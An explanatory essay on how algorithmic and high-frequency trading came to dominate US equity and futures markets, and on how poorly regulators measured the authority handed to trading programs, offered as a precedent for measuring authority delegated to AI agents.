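# Algorithmic trading as a precedent for measuring authority delegated to automated systems

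## What is handed over when a computer trades?

In algorithmic trading, also called automated trading, a computer program decides at least some features of an order to buy or sell, such as its timing, price, size or venue. Over about three decades it grew from a minor part of US share and futures trading into the source of most orders. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, now regards professional trading without algorithms as an exception (*Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, 2026). For much of those three decades, regulators did not themselves measure how much trading the programs did. A similar gap exists today for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions through software tools. Companies are giving them authority to act before any official statistics on that authority exist.

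### Shares, futures and the order book

A share is a part-ownership of a company. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something on a set later date at a price the two sides fix now. It can cover goods such as wheat or oil, or be based on a number such as the level of a share index. The E-mini, an electronically traded futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies, gains or loses $50 for each point the index moves. With the index at 1,000, one contract represents $50,000 worth of shares. A fund that wants to reduce its exposure to the whole market quickly can sell E-minis instead of selling shares in 500 separate companies. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures.

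Most exchanges now bring buyers and sellers together with an order book, an electronic list of the orders still waiting to trade, ranked by price. A trader can send a market order, which trades immediately at whatever prices are available, or a limit order, which trades only at a stated price or better and so may never trade at all. *Types of Orders*, an SEC guide for investors, explains that a market order guarantees a trade but not its price.

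Suppose the buyers waiting in the book for one company's shares want 4,000 at $30.00, another 6,000 at $29.99 and another 10,000 at $29.98. A market order to sell 15,000 shares uses up the first two groups and half of the last, for an average price just under $29.99. The best price the next seller can get is now $29.98, two cents lower than before. On the other side of the book, sellers may be waiting at $30.01 and above. The spread is the gap between the highest price buyers are offering and the lowest price sellers are asking.

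Many of the waiting orders come from intermediaries, traders who buy and sell throughout the day and hold little inventory, so that others can trade immediately. An intermediary hopes to buy at $30.00 and resell at $30.01, and loses money if the price falls before the resale. Volume is the number of shares or contracts traded. Every trade has a buyer and a seller but adds to volume only once, so readers can't tell from volume alone which people or programs were on either side.

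### One order for 1,000,000 shares

A pension fund owns 1,000,000 shares of this company and wants to sell them. At $30 they are worth $30 million, and the buyers in the book want 20,000. A single market order would run through every one of those buyers and keep going down. Displaying the full amount as a limit order is hardly better. Angel, Harris and Spatt (2010), in *Equity Trading in the 21st Century*, a survey commissioned by the trading firm Knight Capital, describe what happens when a large order becomes known: some traders sell ahead of it to profit from the coming fall, and others cancel their buying orders and put them back at lower prices. Large sellers have always had to split their orders and hide the total, and doing so takes a string of decisions:

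- whether to sell at all
- how much to sell, in total and in each piece
- when to start, and how fast to go
- what price to accept for each piece
- which venue to send it to
- when to stop, above all if the price is falling

The venue question is hard because shares trade in so many places. In 2009, US shares traded on several registered exchanges, in about 32 "dark pools" (private venues that do not display their orders to the public) and inside more than 200 brokerage firms that filled customers' orders themselves (SEC, 2010).

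On a traditional exchange floor, a person took most of these decisions. The fund chose the share and the amount, then gave the order to a floor broker, who used experience to work it by selling a little, waiting, and revealing the size only to trusted traders. In the US, an order that allows this freedom is called "not held". The SEC staff guidance *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Rule 606 of Regulation NMS* (2019) describes such an order as typically giving the broker discretion over price and time, whereas a "held" order requires the broker to try to trade immediately. Funds were therefore delegating authority long before computers traded for them, and they worried about it then too. Angel and colleagues report that many clients thought floor brokers unable or unwilling to keep an order secret. At best, the broker's expression gave the order away, and at worst the broker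 tipped off other traders in return for favors.

An execution algorithm is a program that carries out a trade a person or fund has already decided on, usually by splitting it into many small orders. *The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms* (Beason and Wahal, 2020) follows such orders from start to finish. A portfolio manager enters the order into the institution's system, where it passes compliance checks and goes to the trading desk. The desk sends it to a broker as a "parent order", which specifies the stock, whether to buy or sell, the number of shares and the start and end times. The desk can add a limit price and a maximum percentage of market volume. The broker's program then sends out "child orders", mostly automatically, and sets each one's price, how long it stays open, whether other traders can see it and where it goes.

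That last step happens on a large scale. Beason and Wahal studied four standard algorithms at one large broker, which 961 institutions used between 2012 and 2016. About 2.3 million parent orders produced more than 300 million child orders, or about 130 each. The average parent order was for $287,000 and ran for 84 minutes; the pension fund's sale is about a hundred times as large. The small choices also cost money. Even a child order that only waited in the order book moved prices by an average of 0.84 hundredths of a percent within ten seconds, roughly a quarter of a cent on a $30 share. Parent orders with a larger proportion of aggressively priced child orders cost investors noticeably more. Customized algorithms, which the study left out, may behave differently.

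High-frequency trading (HFT) is very fast automated trading for a firm's own account, rather than for a client such as the pension fund, with many orders and small, short-lived positions. An HFT program might buy 200 of the fund's shares at $30.00 and sell them at $30.01 a moment later. People at the firm wrote the strategy and set its limits, but nobody told the program to buy those 200 shares. Within those limits, the program determines whether to trade and in which direction.

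The SEC wrote in 2010 that high-frequency trading (HFT) had no clear definition. It listed traits often attributed to HFT, among them very fast programs, servers placed close to the exchange's own, large numbers of quickly cancelled orders, and ending the day with almost no position. EU law is more exact. It defines HFT as algorithmic trading that combines infrastructure built to cut delays, no human intervention in individual orders, and a high message rate (ESMA, *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading*, 2020). A message rate counts as high if it averages at least two messages a second in a single liquid instrument, or four a second across all liquid instruments on a venue.

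An execution algorithm and an HFT program can look much alike from outside. Both post limit orders and cancel many of them, and Beason and Wahal found that execution algorithms often supply the waiting orders that other people trade against. They do this as a by-product of trying not to pay the spread. The pension fund's program keeps selling until the shares are gone and does not try to buy them back at a profit.

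A typical division of the decisions looks like this, though firms vary:

| Decision | Floor broker | Execution algorithm | HFT program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to trade | Fund | Fund | Program, within the firm's strategy |
| How much | Fund sets the total, broker sizes the pieces | Fund sets the total, program sizes the pieces | Program, up to a position limit |
| When | Broker, if the fund allows it | Fund sets start and end, program times each piece | Program |
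| Price | Broker, within any limit price | Program, within any limit price | Program, within the firm's checks |
| Venue | Broker | Program | Program, among the venues the firm has connected |
| When to stop | Broker or fund | Program, at the total or the end time; the fund can cancel | Program, at preset limits; staff can switch it off |

### Delegated authority

Delegated authority is the set of actions a system may take without a person approving each one, together with the limits on their size and kind. Suppose the pension fund's trader allows the execution algorithm to sell up to 1,000,000 shares of this one stock between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m., at $29 or more, while making up no more than 10 percent of market volume. The algorithm has no other authority. The trader approves the parent order once, and the algorithm then places the child orders without anyone's approval.

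This differs from the legal definition of algorithmic trading. ESMA counts trading as algorithmic if a program determines part of the order, even when a trader must authorize the order before it goes to the market. It rejects the argument, made by some firms, that requiring this authorization means they do no algorithmic trading. A firm could therefore do all of its trading algorithmically without its programs sending any orders on their own. The approval can also be a formality, as when a trader clears several hundred orders with one click.

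Authority also differs from capability, which is what a system could do if nobody restricted it. The algorithms that Beason and Wahal studied traded more than 5,000 different securities, but a program working on the pension fund's order is allowed to trade only one. Authority is also separate from use (how often a system runs) and speed. A program with very wide permissions can sit idle for weeks, and a program that decides once a month which shares a fund should own has authority over whether to sell, which an execution algorithm never gets. Speed matters mainly because it shortens the time a person has to step in.

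Trading volume is a poor guide to how much authority a program has. A second pension fund might use the same algorithm to sell the same number of shares, but set no limit price and no cap on its share of volume. On a quiet day both programs would sell 1,000,000 shares at about $30, but on a bad day the second could lose far more. If a program may sell *N* shares, the starting price is *P* and the limit price is *L*, the most it can lose against the starting price is *N* × (*P* − *L*). For the first fund that is 1,000,000 × ($30 − $29), or $1 million. The second fund has no limit price, so *L* is zero and it could lose the entire $30 million, leaving aside any checks by the broker or the exchange. Its program could also keep selling into a falling market and push the price down for everyone else.

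An HFT program that bought 500,000 shares and sold 500,000 on the same day would also have the same volume. If its firm allowed it to hold up to 50,000 shares in each of 200 companies, at around $30 a share, it could build a position of $300 million without further approval. It might never come near that figure, in which case its trades would not show that it had permission to do so.

Firms usually enforce restrictions on a trading program with pre-trade limits, which automatically block an order above a set size, price or exposure before it reaches the market. ESMA reports that most of the investment firms in a 2024 EU review had such limits, but that firms implemented them differently and not always robustly. A program can therefore have more authority in practice than its firm has given it on paper.

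Several firms may share the authority over one order. A fund's broker often rents its algorithms from another broker, and SEC staff had to decide which of the two was exercising discretion. They said a broker exercises discretion when it picks venues, chooses among algorithms or adjusts their settings, or even tells the other broker to trade "passively" or "aggressively". An unspoken routine between the two firms is enough to count. ESMA, the EU markets supervisor, focuses on responsibility instead, and considers that an investment firm using somebody else's algorithm remains fully responsible for meeting the rules on algorithmic trading.

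Trading is a useful precedent because it is an early and very large case of people handing consequential decisions to machines, and because records of the process exist. Institutions and brokers exchange orders in a standard message format, with a separate timestamp at each step, so Beason and Wahal could link a fund's instructions to every child order that followed and to what the trade cost. Few outsiders have seen such records, because institutions guard their trading plans and brokers guard their designs. The broker in this case supplied its records on condition of anonymity, with the clients' identities masked.

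## How did automated trading come to handle most equity and futures volume?

Computers were first used in US share trading to deliver orders faster. *The Need For Speed*, a paper from the think tank Third Way, cites an SEC estimate that in 1975 an ordinary investor's order took from several minutes to an hour to get from a brokerage's branch office to its broker on the exchange floor. Over the next three decades, exchanges, brokers and regulators removed one manual step after another, usually to solve a specific problem.

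### Electronic delivery, human execution

On March 1, 1976, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) began testing DOT, a system that sent small orders over data lines to the specialist, the exchange member who ran the auction in a particular stock. At first DOT took market orders of fewer than 200 shares. By 1993 its successor, SuperDot, accepted market orders of up to 30,099 shares and sorted the waiting limit orders on the specialist's screen (Hasbrouck, Sofianos and Sosebee, 1993, *New York Stock Exchange Systems and Trading Procedures*).

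Specialists still executed all trades themselves, with a few exceptions such as odd-lot orders. A market order stayed on the screen for an average of 28 seconds until the specialist matched it with a waiting order, a floor broker's order or the specialist's own inventory. Machines had taken over the messenger's work and some of the clerk's. Small investors got faster service, and specialists could handle more volume without giving up their role. In 1992 SuperDot carried about 75 percent of orders but only 28 percent of share volume, because large orders still went by telephone to floor brokers.

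The NYSE belonged to its floor brokers, floor traders and specialists, who preferred face-to-face trading and welcomed technology only if it left their business alone, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*. Some forty years before the exchange automated its trading, a joint NYSE and IBM team proposed replacing face-to-face dealing with terminals. Management suppressed the team's report without showing it to the board, according to *Déjà Vu All Over Again*, a trade-press article from Mondo Visione.

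Program trading, the buying or selling of a whole basket of shares at once, spread in the 1980s. It shifted a bigger decision to computers, which now worked out what to buy and when, although specialists still completed the trades. If S&P 500 futures traded at 302 while the shares in the index were worth only 300, a firm could sell the futures, buy all 500 shares and lock in the two-point gap, leaving aside interest and dividends. No person could price 500 shares and write 500 orders before the gap closed, but a computer could, and the exchange's data lines could carry the orders to the floor. Brokers' own trading desks and large funds gained most. Computer-generated selling also played a part in the crash of October 1987.

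### Electronic networks and the penny

The other large US share market, Nasdaq, had no trading floor. Dealers posted prices on screens and profited from the spread. Instinet, an electronic system that let institutions trade with each other, had existed since 1969. In 1986 the SEC allowed it to operate as a broker, without the duties of an exchange. By January 1996 it handled about 15 percent of Nasdaq's volume, according to the SEC's *Order Execution Obligations* (1996).

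Share prices then moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz pointed out that dealers in many of the busiest Nasdaq stocks avoided the odd eighths, so that spreads rarely fell below 25 cents. The SEC responded in 1996 with the Order Handling Rules. Before then, if a dealer publicly offered to buy at $20 and sell at $20.25, and a customer asked to buy at $20.125, the dealer could leave that customer's better price out of the public quote. The new rules required dealers to display it, and to publish any better price they were quoting privately on an electronic network.

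New networks quickly appeared. By 1999 they traded about a third as much as Nasdaq, and one of them, Island, did a tenth of Nasdaq's volume with 19 employees and no dealers, according to the SEC Historical Society. On these networks, a program matched buyers with sellers and determined the price of each trade. Investors benefited because they could compete directly with dealers, whose spreads shrank. Trading firms could also use their own programs to trade there without going through a dealer.

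Stock markets next stopped quoting prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1997 Bernard Madoff, then a prominent dealer, started quoting in sixteenths after a quarrel with the NYSE over orders, and the exchanges followed within days. Under pressure from the SEC, the markets had moved to pennies by April 2001.

Between $30.00 and $30.25 there are three possible prices in eighths and 26 in pennies. The change to pennies spread buy and sell orders over more prices, with fewer shares at each. A trader could also step ahead of a waiting order by offering one cent more, instead of 12.5 cents. A large order therefore required many more small choices about price and size, and programs could make them more cheaply than people. Markets Media's *Market Structure Changes Assessed*, a trade-press article, traces order slicing and algorithmic trading to this change. Small investors benefited from narrower spreads.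 NYSE specialists also benefited at first, because they were well placed to step ahead by a penny.

### Regulation NMS and the NYSE

By this time fast electronic markets and the slow NYSE floor traded many of the same shares, under linking rules from the 1970s that treated both alike. If the floor showed shares for sale at $30.01 and an electronic market showed them at $30.02, the electronic market was supposed to avoid trading at $30.02. It could send the order to the floor, but the better price might be gone by the time the floor responded.

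Under the SEC's *Regulation NMS* (2005), markets had to respect a better price elsewhere only if it was "immediately and automatically accessible", so they could now ignore a price that needed a specialist's attention. The SEC put the usual response time at one second for automated markets and fifteen for manual ones, and predicted a "significant expansion of automated trading" in exchange-listed shares. A program could now calculate where to send each order. Electronic markets and the firms with the fastest connections to them benefited most clearly, even though the SEC had said that long-term investors' interests should come before those of short-term traders when the two conflicted.

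The NYSE eased its limits on automatic execution between October 2006 and January 2007, when it introduced the Hybrid Market. Since 2000 it had allowed automatic execution only for limit orders of up to 1,099 shares. Hendershott and Moulton (2007), in *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market*, explain that the exchange raised the maximum to one million shares, included market orders and made automatic execution the default. The exchange gave three reasons: customers wanted a choice between speed and the auction, volume was growing, and Regulation NMS protected only fast quotes. It also gave specialists the right to trade through their own algorithms.

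The exchange kept one limit on automatic trading. If a share's price moved too far too quickly, automatic trading in it stopped and the specialist took over. Just after the launch, automatic trading was available 98.9 percent of the time, and the exchange loosened this limit further in February 2007.

The trading floor's share of NYSE volume had been falling for years. Earlier studies cited by Hendershott and Moulton put it at 70 percent in 1990–91 and 55 percent in 1997. It was a little over 20 percent by June 2006 and less than 10 percent by mid-2007. By contrast, the SEC Historical Society says SuperDot handled 90 percent of volume by about 1999. That is probably a share of orders, since Hendershott and Moulton's data from the exchange show roughly equal floor and electronic volume that year. Neither source's figures separate electronic orders generated by programs from those entered by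 people.

In 2010 the SEC published a before-and-after comparison for NYSE-listed shares:

| Measure | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE's share of volume | 79.1% (January) | 25.1% (October) |
| Time to execute a small order at the NYSE | 10.1 seconds (January) | 0.7 seconds (October) |
| Shares traded per day, all venues | 2.1 billion | 5.9 billion (January–October) |
| Trades per day, all venues | 2.9 million | 22.1 million (January–October) |
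| Average trade | 724 shares | 268 shares (January–October) |

Volume rose to 2.8 times its earlier level while the average trade shrank to a little over a third of its former size, so the number of trades rose to 7.6 times its earlier level. Much of the increase in trades therefore came from the same kind of business being done in smaller trades. The SEC said that the figures did not show whether long-term investors were better off. They don't measure the automated share either, though 22.1 million trades in a six-and-a-half-hour day is more than 900 a second. The steep fall in the NYSE's share overstates the loss to its parent company, which by then owned a second, all-electronic exchange, NYSE Arca.

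### From pits to screens

Futures markets automated separately from equity markets, under a different regulator. Until the 1990s US futures traded almost entirely in pits, where traders stood in a ring, shouted prices and signalled with their hands. Many were "locals", who traded with their own money and acted as intermediaries. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) opened its electronic platform, Globex, in 1992, but at first used it for trading when the pits were shut. This posed little threat to the members, who owned the exchange and made their living on its floor.

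In September 1997 CME launched the E-mini, a smaller version of its S&P 500 contract that traded only on its electronic platform, Globex, even during the day. The large contract stayed in the pit. CME aimed the E-mini at small investors, so it did not look like a replacement for the floor. But both contracts tracked the same index, and a program could read the E-mini's order book and trade on it directly, which was impossible in the pit. By the mid-2000s the E-mini was the main market. A computer matched the orders, and trading firms' programs increasingly did the work of the locals, the floor traders who traded for their own accounts. Locals lost the advantage of being on the floor, which benefited customers outside Chicago.

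In 1997 and 1998 an all-electronic exchange in Frankfurt took almost the entire market in German government bond futures from a London pit, which showed other exchanges the risk of delaying electronic trading. CME became a company with shareholders in 2000, and they cared more about total volume than about preserving places on the floor.

Physical commodities, such as grain and oil, moved to electronic trading later. The Chicago Board of Trade began offering daytime electronic trading in its main grain futures in August 2006. The New York Mercantile Exchange began daytime trading of its energy futures on Globex the same year, after an electronic rival started taking its crude oil business.

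Several things probably delayed electronic trading in agricultural and energy futures. Exchange members had strong reasons to protect their trading pits. Many contracts, especially those for distant delivery months, traded too rarely to keep an electronic order book full. Farmers, processors and oil companies often placed large or complicated orders that a broker could negotiate in person. Financial futures were also easier to automate because a program could compare the E-mini with shares whose prices were already electronic, while wheat in a silo had no comparable electronic price. It is hard to say how much each reason mattered.

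CME closed most of its futures pits in July 2015, when they handled about 1 percent of its futures volume. Some options pits lasted longer, partly because options orders often combine several contracts in one deal. At a hearing in 2016, the chairman of the House Committee on Agriculture called algorithmic trading essential to the futures markets (*Examining the CFTC's Proposed Rule*, 2016).

### Why it was hard to refuse

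Using algorithms was voluntary, but trading without them became more expensive as more firms adopted them. Suppose an intermediary offers to buy 1,000 shares at $30.00, hoping to resell them at $30.01 for a profit of $10. E-mini futures prices suddenly fall, and the shares are worth only $29.95. A program can sell to the intermediary at $30.00 before a person has time to cancel the offer. The intermediary loses $50, the profit from five successful trades. A slow intermediary can protect itself only by offering worse prices, which brings it less business.

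Exchanges had a similar problem, because slow execution could lose them orders. Hendershott and Moulton cite research by Boehmer, Jennings and Wei, who found that a market received more orders after its reported execution speed improved. Once Regulation NMS let other markets ignore slow quotes, an exchange that insisted on human execution also risked being left out of others' routing programs. Brokers had to watch dozens of venues at once and compete on falling commissions, which made it expensive to use a floor broker to sell shares in small pieces. Angel and colleagues write that the biggest losers were the intermediaries who did not adapt successfully.

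A pension fund could still ask for a person to handle its order, but that person increasingly used an algorithm and traded against other people's algorithms, whatever the fund preferred.

### Who decided?

Automated trading spread through many separate decisions, and no single one authorized it. The 1996 rules addressed hidden prices, the move to pennies addressed artificially wide spreads, and Regulation NMS addressed several disputes that had built up between markets. The SEC Historical Society describes Regulation NMS as "more a bundle of remedies than a grand design". Larry Harris, the SEC's chief economist at the time, recalled that the agency had four issues to work on and lumped them together. The SEC adopted the regulation by three votes to two. Exchanges made other decisions, such as listing the E-mini, for commercial reasons, and thousands of firms separately chose to buy or write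 trading programs.

The closest thing to a founding decision was a 1975 law in which Congress told the SEC to help link the share markets and praised the potential of new data processing. The law did not address how much programs should be allowed to decide. Mahoney argues in *Equity Market Structure Regulation* that SEC rules became key determinants of how shares trade. That is hard to dispute for the years after 2005, when the rules directly rewarded automatic quotes and the SEC expected more automated trading to follow. But the SEC did not set a target for automation or a limit on it. Futures trading also became automated to much the same degree without Regulation NMS, which suggests that competition would have pushed share trading in this direction anyway, though perhaps more slowly.

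### Lower costs, and complaints

Trading became much cheaper for most investors. Angel and colleagues report that by 2009 the spread on many heavily traded shares was only a penny or two. With a spread of 12.5 cents, someone who bought 500 shares and immediately sold them would lose $62.50, before commissions; with a one-cent spread the loss is $5. Online brokers' commissions also fell, and the number of shares on offer at the best prices rose. Spreads on smaller companies' shares fell less consistently, and spreads in general jumped during the 2008 financial crisis. The trading firm that commissioned the survey had an interest in favorable findings, but the authors kept editorial control and other evidence supports their conclusions. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that algorithmic trading had improved many measures of market quality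 in normal conditions, but that some kinds may make periods of stress worse.

It's less clear how much of the saving came from automation itself. Spreads fell sharply when the minimum price step shrank from an eighth of a dollar to a sixteenth and then to a cent, and a spread can't be narrower than the step. The NYSE's Hybrid Market offers a cleaner test because the exchange introduced it at different times for different stocks, while the price step stayed the same. Hendershott and Moulton compared 500 NYSE stocks with 500 similar Nasdaq stocks and found that trading costs and short-term price swings rose on the NYSE as floor trading declined.

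*Automation, speed, and stock market quality* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2011), the published version of the research, attributes the wider spreads to a greater risk of trading with someone better informed. It also reports that prices became more efficient, meaning that they contained less noise. The study covers one exchange over a short period, and the wider spreads do not cancel the long fall in costs. But the floor had been useful in encouraging cooperation, because brokers and specialists who met every day could punish anyone who took advantage of them. *Automated Versus Floor Trading*, a comparison of costs in Paris and New York, likewise suggests that automated systems may not fully reproduce the benefits of human intermediaries.

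Some also complained that it was unfair for exchanges to sell faster data feeds, and space beside their own servers, to firms that could pay for them. According to the SEC Historical Society, Harris said in 2017 that access to market data was "not quite a level playing field". At the start of 2002, traders on Nasdaq canceled fewer than 10 orders for every one that traded. By the end of 2009, they canceled more than 30. Angel and colleagues defended many of these cancellations as ordinary price updates by electronic intermediaries. They were more worried about brokers that let clients' programs trade in the broker's name without adequate automatic checks. They also warned that no market-wide system existed to deal with a computer-generated meltdown as it happened.

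### Trading up to 2026

On March 23, 2020, the NYSE closed its floor because of the pandemic, but trading continued electronically. SIFMA (2020), the US securities industry's trade association, examined whether the exchange was losing business as a result of the closure. The floor partly reopened in May.

Since then the main shift has been between kinds of electronic trading. ESMA's *Call for evidence on the market structure of European equity markets* (2026) shows that continuous trading on the public order books of Europe's main regulated exchanges fell from an average of 35 percent of share turnover in 2022 to 27 percent in 2025. On alternative venues it fell from 19.4 to 17.7 percent. More trading now takes place in auctions, particularly at the end of the day, and with firms that fill clients' orders from their own inventory.

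A study for Europe's exchanges warned that this could make prices less reliable, while one co-published by the bank Goldman Sachs stressed that it gave investors more choice. The US has moved in a similar direction. In September 2009, dark pools and brokers' internal systems handled about a quarter of US share volume, by the SEC's count, and by early 2025 off-exchange trading made up about half of all volume. An algorithm executing a pension fund's order today therefore has to choose among several ways of trading as well as among venues.

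## What did regulators know about the automated share before 2010?

After the stock market crash of 1987, US regulators found that they often could not tell from their records who had been selling. The problem remained in 2010, when the SEC relied on figures from the press to describe the growth of high-frequency trading (HFT).

### The crash of October 1987

On Monday, October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones index of 30 large US companies fell 22.6 percent, compared with 12.8 percent on the worst day of the 1929 crash. President Reagan appointed the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), led by the investment banker Nicholas Brady, and gave it 60 days to find out what had happened.

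The task force attributed much of the selling to portfolio insurance, a strategy meant to let pension funds and other large investors gain from a rising market while limiting their losses in a falling one. A computer model calculated how much of a fund to hold in shares and how much in cash at each level of the market, with fewer shares as prices fell. After a 10 percent fall, a typical model required a fund to sell more than 20 percent of its portfolio at whatever price it could get. If prices kept falling, the fund had to sell again.

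Most portfolio insurers sold index futures in Chicago instead of shares, and several had no authority to trade their clients' shares. Program traders then bought the cheap futures and sold shares in New York, a trade known as index arbitrage. By the weekend before the crash, the insurers' models required total sales of at least $12 billion, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could anticipate the remaining sales and sold before the insurers did.

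On the Monday, portfolio insurers sold futures worth $4 billion, over 40 percent of futures volume excluding trades by the floor's own intermediaries. Three insurers also sold almost $2 billion of shares, out of just under $21 billion sold on the NYSE. A few mutual funds facing customer withdrawals sold another $900 million.

The models produced instructions that people had to carry out. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70 percent of its remaining shares on Monday. That day, portfolio insurers sold a small fraction of what the models called for, so volume figures greatly understate how much the funds had planned to sell by formula.

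The task force could be fairly exact about futures because that market's records linked trades to customers. The stock exchanges had "no system which details trades and trading times by customer." Their records gave only the broker's name and whether the broker was trading for itself or for someone else, so the task force could not tell from them whether a sale through a large broker came from a portfolio insurer or an individual investor.

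The task force's staff had to assemble the rest from brokers' transactions, large institutions' settlement records, orders sent through DOT (the NYSE's electronic order system), samples of trades from big investors, and interviews with hundreds of people. They could assign 78 percent of S&P 500 futures sales on October 19 to a type of trader. Their table of share sales by large institutions covers less than 40 percent of the NYSE total. It leaves out individuals, institutions that traded less than $10 million a day and some big brokers.

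The task force recommended that every major market record the time of each trade and the name of the ultimate customer. Other official studies analyzed the crash differently, and *October 19* (1988), a reading list on the crash by SEC commissioner Joseph Grundfest, referred to the "conflicting analyses."

### What the program-trading figures counted

The task force produced an early official figure for computer-generated share trading. Basket trades sent through DOT, including index arbitrage and plain selling, came to about $4 billion on October 19, or almost 20 percent of NYSE sales. On October 14, index arbitrage alone made up 17 percent of volume, about twice its normal level.

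After the crash, the NYSE published regular figures on program trading, which it defined as buying or selling a basket of at least 15 different stocks worth $1 million or more in total. The definition applied regardless of who or what had made the decision. The figures included sales by a manager who personally chose to sell a little of every stock in an index fund, but not trades by a program that bought and sold one company's shares thousands of times a day, or by an execution algorithm selling 1,000,000 shares of a single company for a pension fund. They also left out portfolio insurers' futures sales. The figures could therefore be higher or lower than the true automated share, and they became a worse guide to it as firms automated more of their trading in single stocks.

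From June 1995 the SEC also required brokers that ran automated trading systems to keep records and report on them. The NASD, the securities dealers' association, told its members about the requirement in a notice, *SEC Approves Recordkeeping And Reporting Requirements For Trading Systems Operated By Broker/Dealers*. The requirement applied to trading venues, so it covered orders that people typed into these systems but not orders that programs sent to the NYSE.

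### A rule that took two decades

Congress responded to the crash, and to another sharp fall in October 1989, with the Market Reform Act of 1990. According to the SEC (1994), legislators thought the agency had been unable to analyze the trading because it lacked specific authority to collect the data. The act let the SEC require large traders to identify themselves, and require brokers to keep records of those traders' transactions and hand them over on request.

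The SEC proposed a rule in 1991 and revised it in 1994 but did not adopt it. It returned to the idea in April 2010.

| Version | Who would have to register | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Anyone trading 100,000 shares or $4 million in a day, or doing any program trading | SEC revised it |
| 1994 | Anyone trading 200,000 shares worth at least $2 million, or any number worth $10 million, in a day, or doing any program trading | SEC did not adopt it |
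| 2010 | Anyone trading 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month | SEC adopted a rule in July 2011 |

In the meantime the SEC relied on "blue sheets", requests to brokers for trading records, named for the color of the original paper forms. The SEC (2001) required brokers to answer these requests electronically and later to add codes that helped link accounts at different firms. But it had designed the system for investigating suspected insider trading or manipulation, usually in a few stocks over a short period. The SEC's *Large Trader Reporting System* (2010) explains why the system did not work for a whole market. Brokers had no firm deadline, large requests took a long time, and staff often had to ask more than once. The move to penny prices had also greatly increased the number of transactions. Above all, the data did not include the time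 of each trade.

The exchanges' own audit trails put trades in time order, but they generally identified only the brokers and not their customers. Suppose a stock falls from $30 to $29 between 2:00 and 2:10 p.m., and investigators want to know who was selling. The audit trail lists the sales in order, with the brokers' names. The blue sheets show the customer accounts and the price of each sale, but not the time. If the stock had also traded at $29.50 that morning, a customer's sale at that price could have happened then or during the fall. SEC staff did use prices to estimate times, but it took a great deal of work even for one stock.

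The SEC also said that blue-sheet data lacked the customer's identity, although its rule required brokers to supply customers' names and tax numbers. The SEC probably meant that no common identifier linked a trader's accounts at several brokers. The 2010 proposal would give each large trader a number to pass on to all its brokers. According to the SEC's announcement (2010), brokers would add only this number and the time of the trade to the blue-sheet data, and would have to make the records available the next morning. Mary Schapiro, the SEC's chairman, said in *Opening Statement at the SEC Open Meeting* (2010) that the agency "must be able to readily identify large traders."

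Congress authorized large trader reporting in 1990, so a lack of legal power can explain the missing data only up to then. The SEC adopted its *Large Trader Reporting* rule almost 21 years later, after the flash crash of May 6, 2010 had added to the case for it. Large traders had to start registering in December 2011 and brokers had until the end of April 2012 to comply, according to the National Law Review's *Securities and Exchange Commission Adopts Large Trader Reporting Rule* (2011). In August 2013 the SEC was still dealing with brokers' requests for relief from parts of the rule (SEC, 2013).

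Even a complete list of large traders would not have shown the automated share, because a mutual fund that gave all its orders to human brokers would need an identification number just as an HFT firm would. When a program made trading decisions without human intervention, the SEC proposed to attribute those decisions to the firm, through the people who had designed the program. This approach made clear which firm was responsible, but the number alone did not show how much the firm had left to its programs.

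### Where the 73 percent came from

In January 2010 the SEC wrote that estimates of HFT's share of US equity volume varied widely but were typically 50 percent or higher. It cited a Reuters article that gave 60 percent and a *Wall Street Journal* article that said more than half. It acknowledged that the lack of a clear definition might be one reason the estimates differed so much.

The April proposal repeated these figures and added two more. An article in the trade publication *Advanced Trading* put HFT's share at 73 percent, and a *Wall Street Journal* blog gave an estimate of under 25 percent for five years earlier. The SEC concluded that the upward trend was clear.

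Robert Iati, a partner at the consulting firm TABB Group, published the 73 percent figure in July 2009 in a commentary on the theft of trading software. Later that month, *High-frequency trading under scrutiny* (Mackenzie, 2009), a *Financial Times* article, put TABB's estimate at "as much as 73 per cent", up from 30 percent in 2005. The starting point also depended on the source.

TABB's research director, Sussman (2009), told a Senate committee that the firm's clients included pension plans, brokers, exchanges and high-frequency firms, and that its studies kept it in constant contact with head traders at large money managers. Even a fund trader who knows the market well, however, usually can't see who is on the other side of a trade on an exchange, let alone whether the decision to trade was automated.

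In September 2009 TABB cut its estimate to 70 percent and published a 500-word explanation of its method, which it normally kept private. TABB acknowledged "definitional ambiguities and a lack of empirical evidence" about the exact share in its announcement, published by Mondo Visione as *New TABB Group Research On US Equity High-Frequency Trading Examines Strategies, Sizing* (2009). The SEC was still citing 73 percent seven months later.

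TABB described its 70 percent figure as the proportion of volume and trades that "involve" high-frequency strategies. If TABB counted each trade with a high-frequency trader on at least one side, these traders could have done anywhere from 35 to 70 percent of all buying and selling. Their share would be 35 percent if they never traded with each other, and 70 percent if they were on both sides of every trade that TABB counted.

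The 70 and 73 percent figures also cover only HFT. A trade between a pension fund's execution algorithm and a mutual fund's would not count as HFT in either figure, although programs handled both sides. The total automated share was therefore probably higher than HFT's share, but these estimates could not show by how much.

*New World Order* (2009), by Aite Group, another consulting firm, gave a similar figure, attributing more than 60 percent of average daily US equity volume to high-frequency firms. This makes it less likely that TABB's figure was wildly wrong, but the evidence would be stronger if either firm had worked from records that identified the traders.

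### Could regulators act on rough estimates?

The SEC arguably did not need a precise figure. HFT had clearly grown a great deal, whether its share was 50 percent or 73 percent. On the same day as its January 2010 release, more than three months before the flash crash, the SEC proposed a rule on the risk checks brokers must have when clients trade through them. A single client's faulty program could do serious damage if it had no limits, even if HFT made up a small share of trading.

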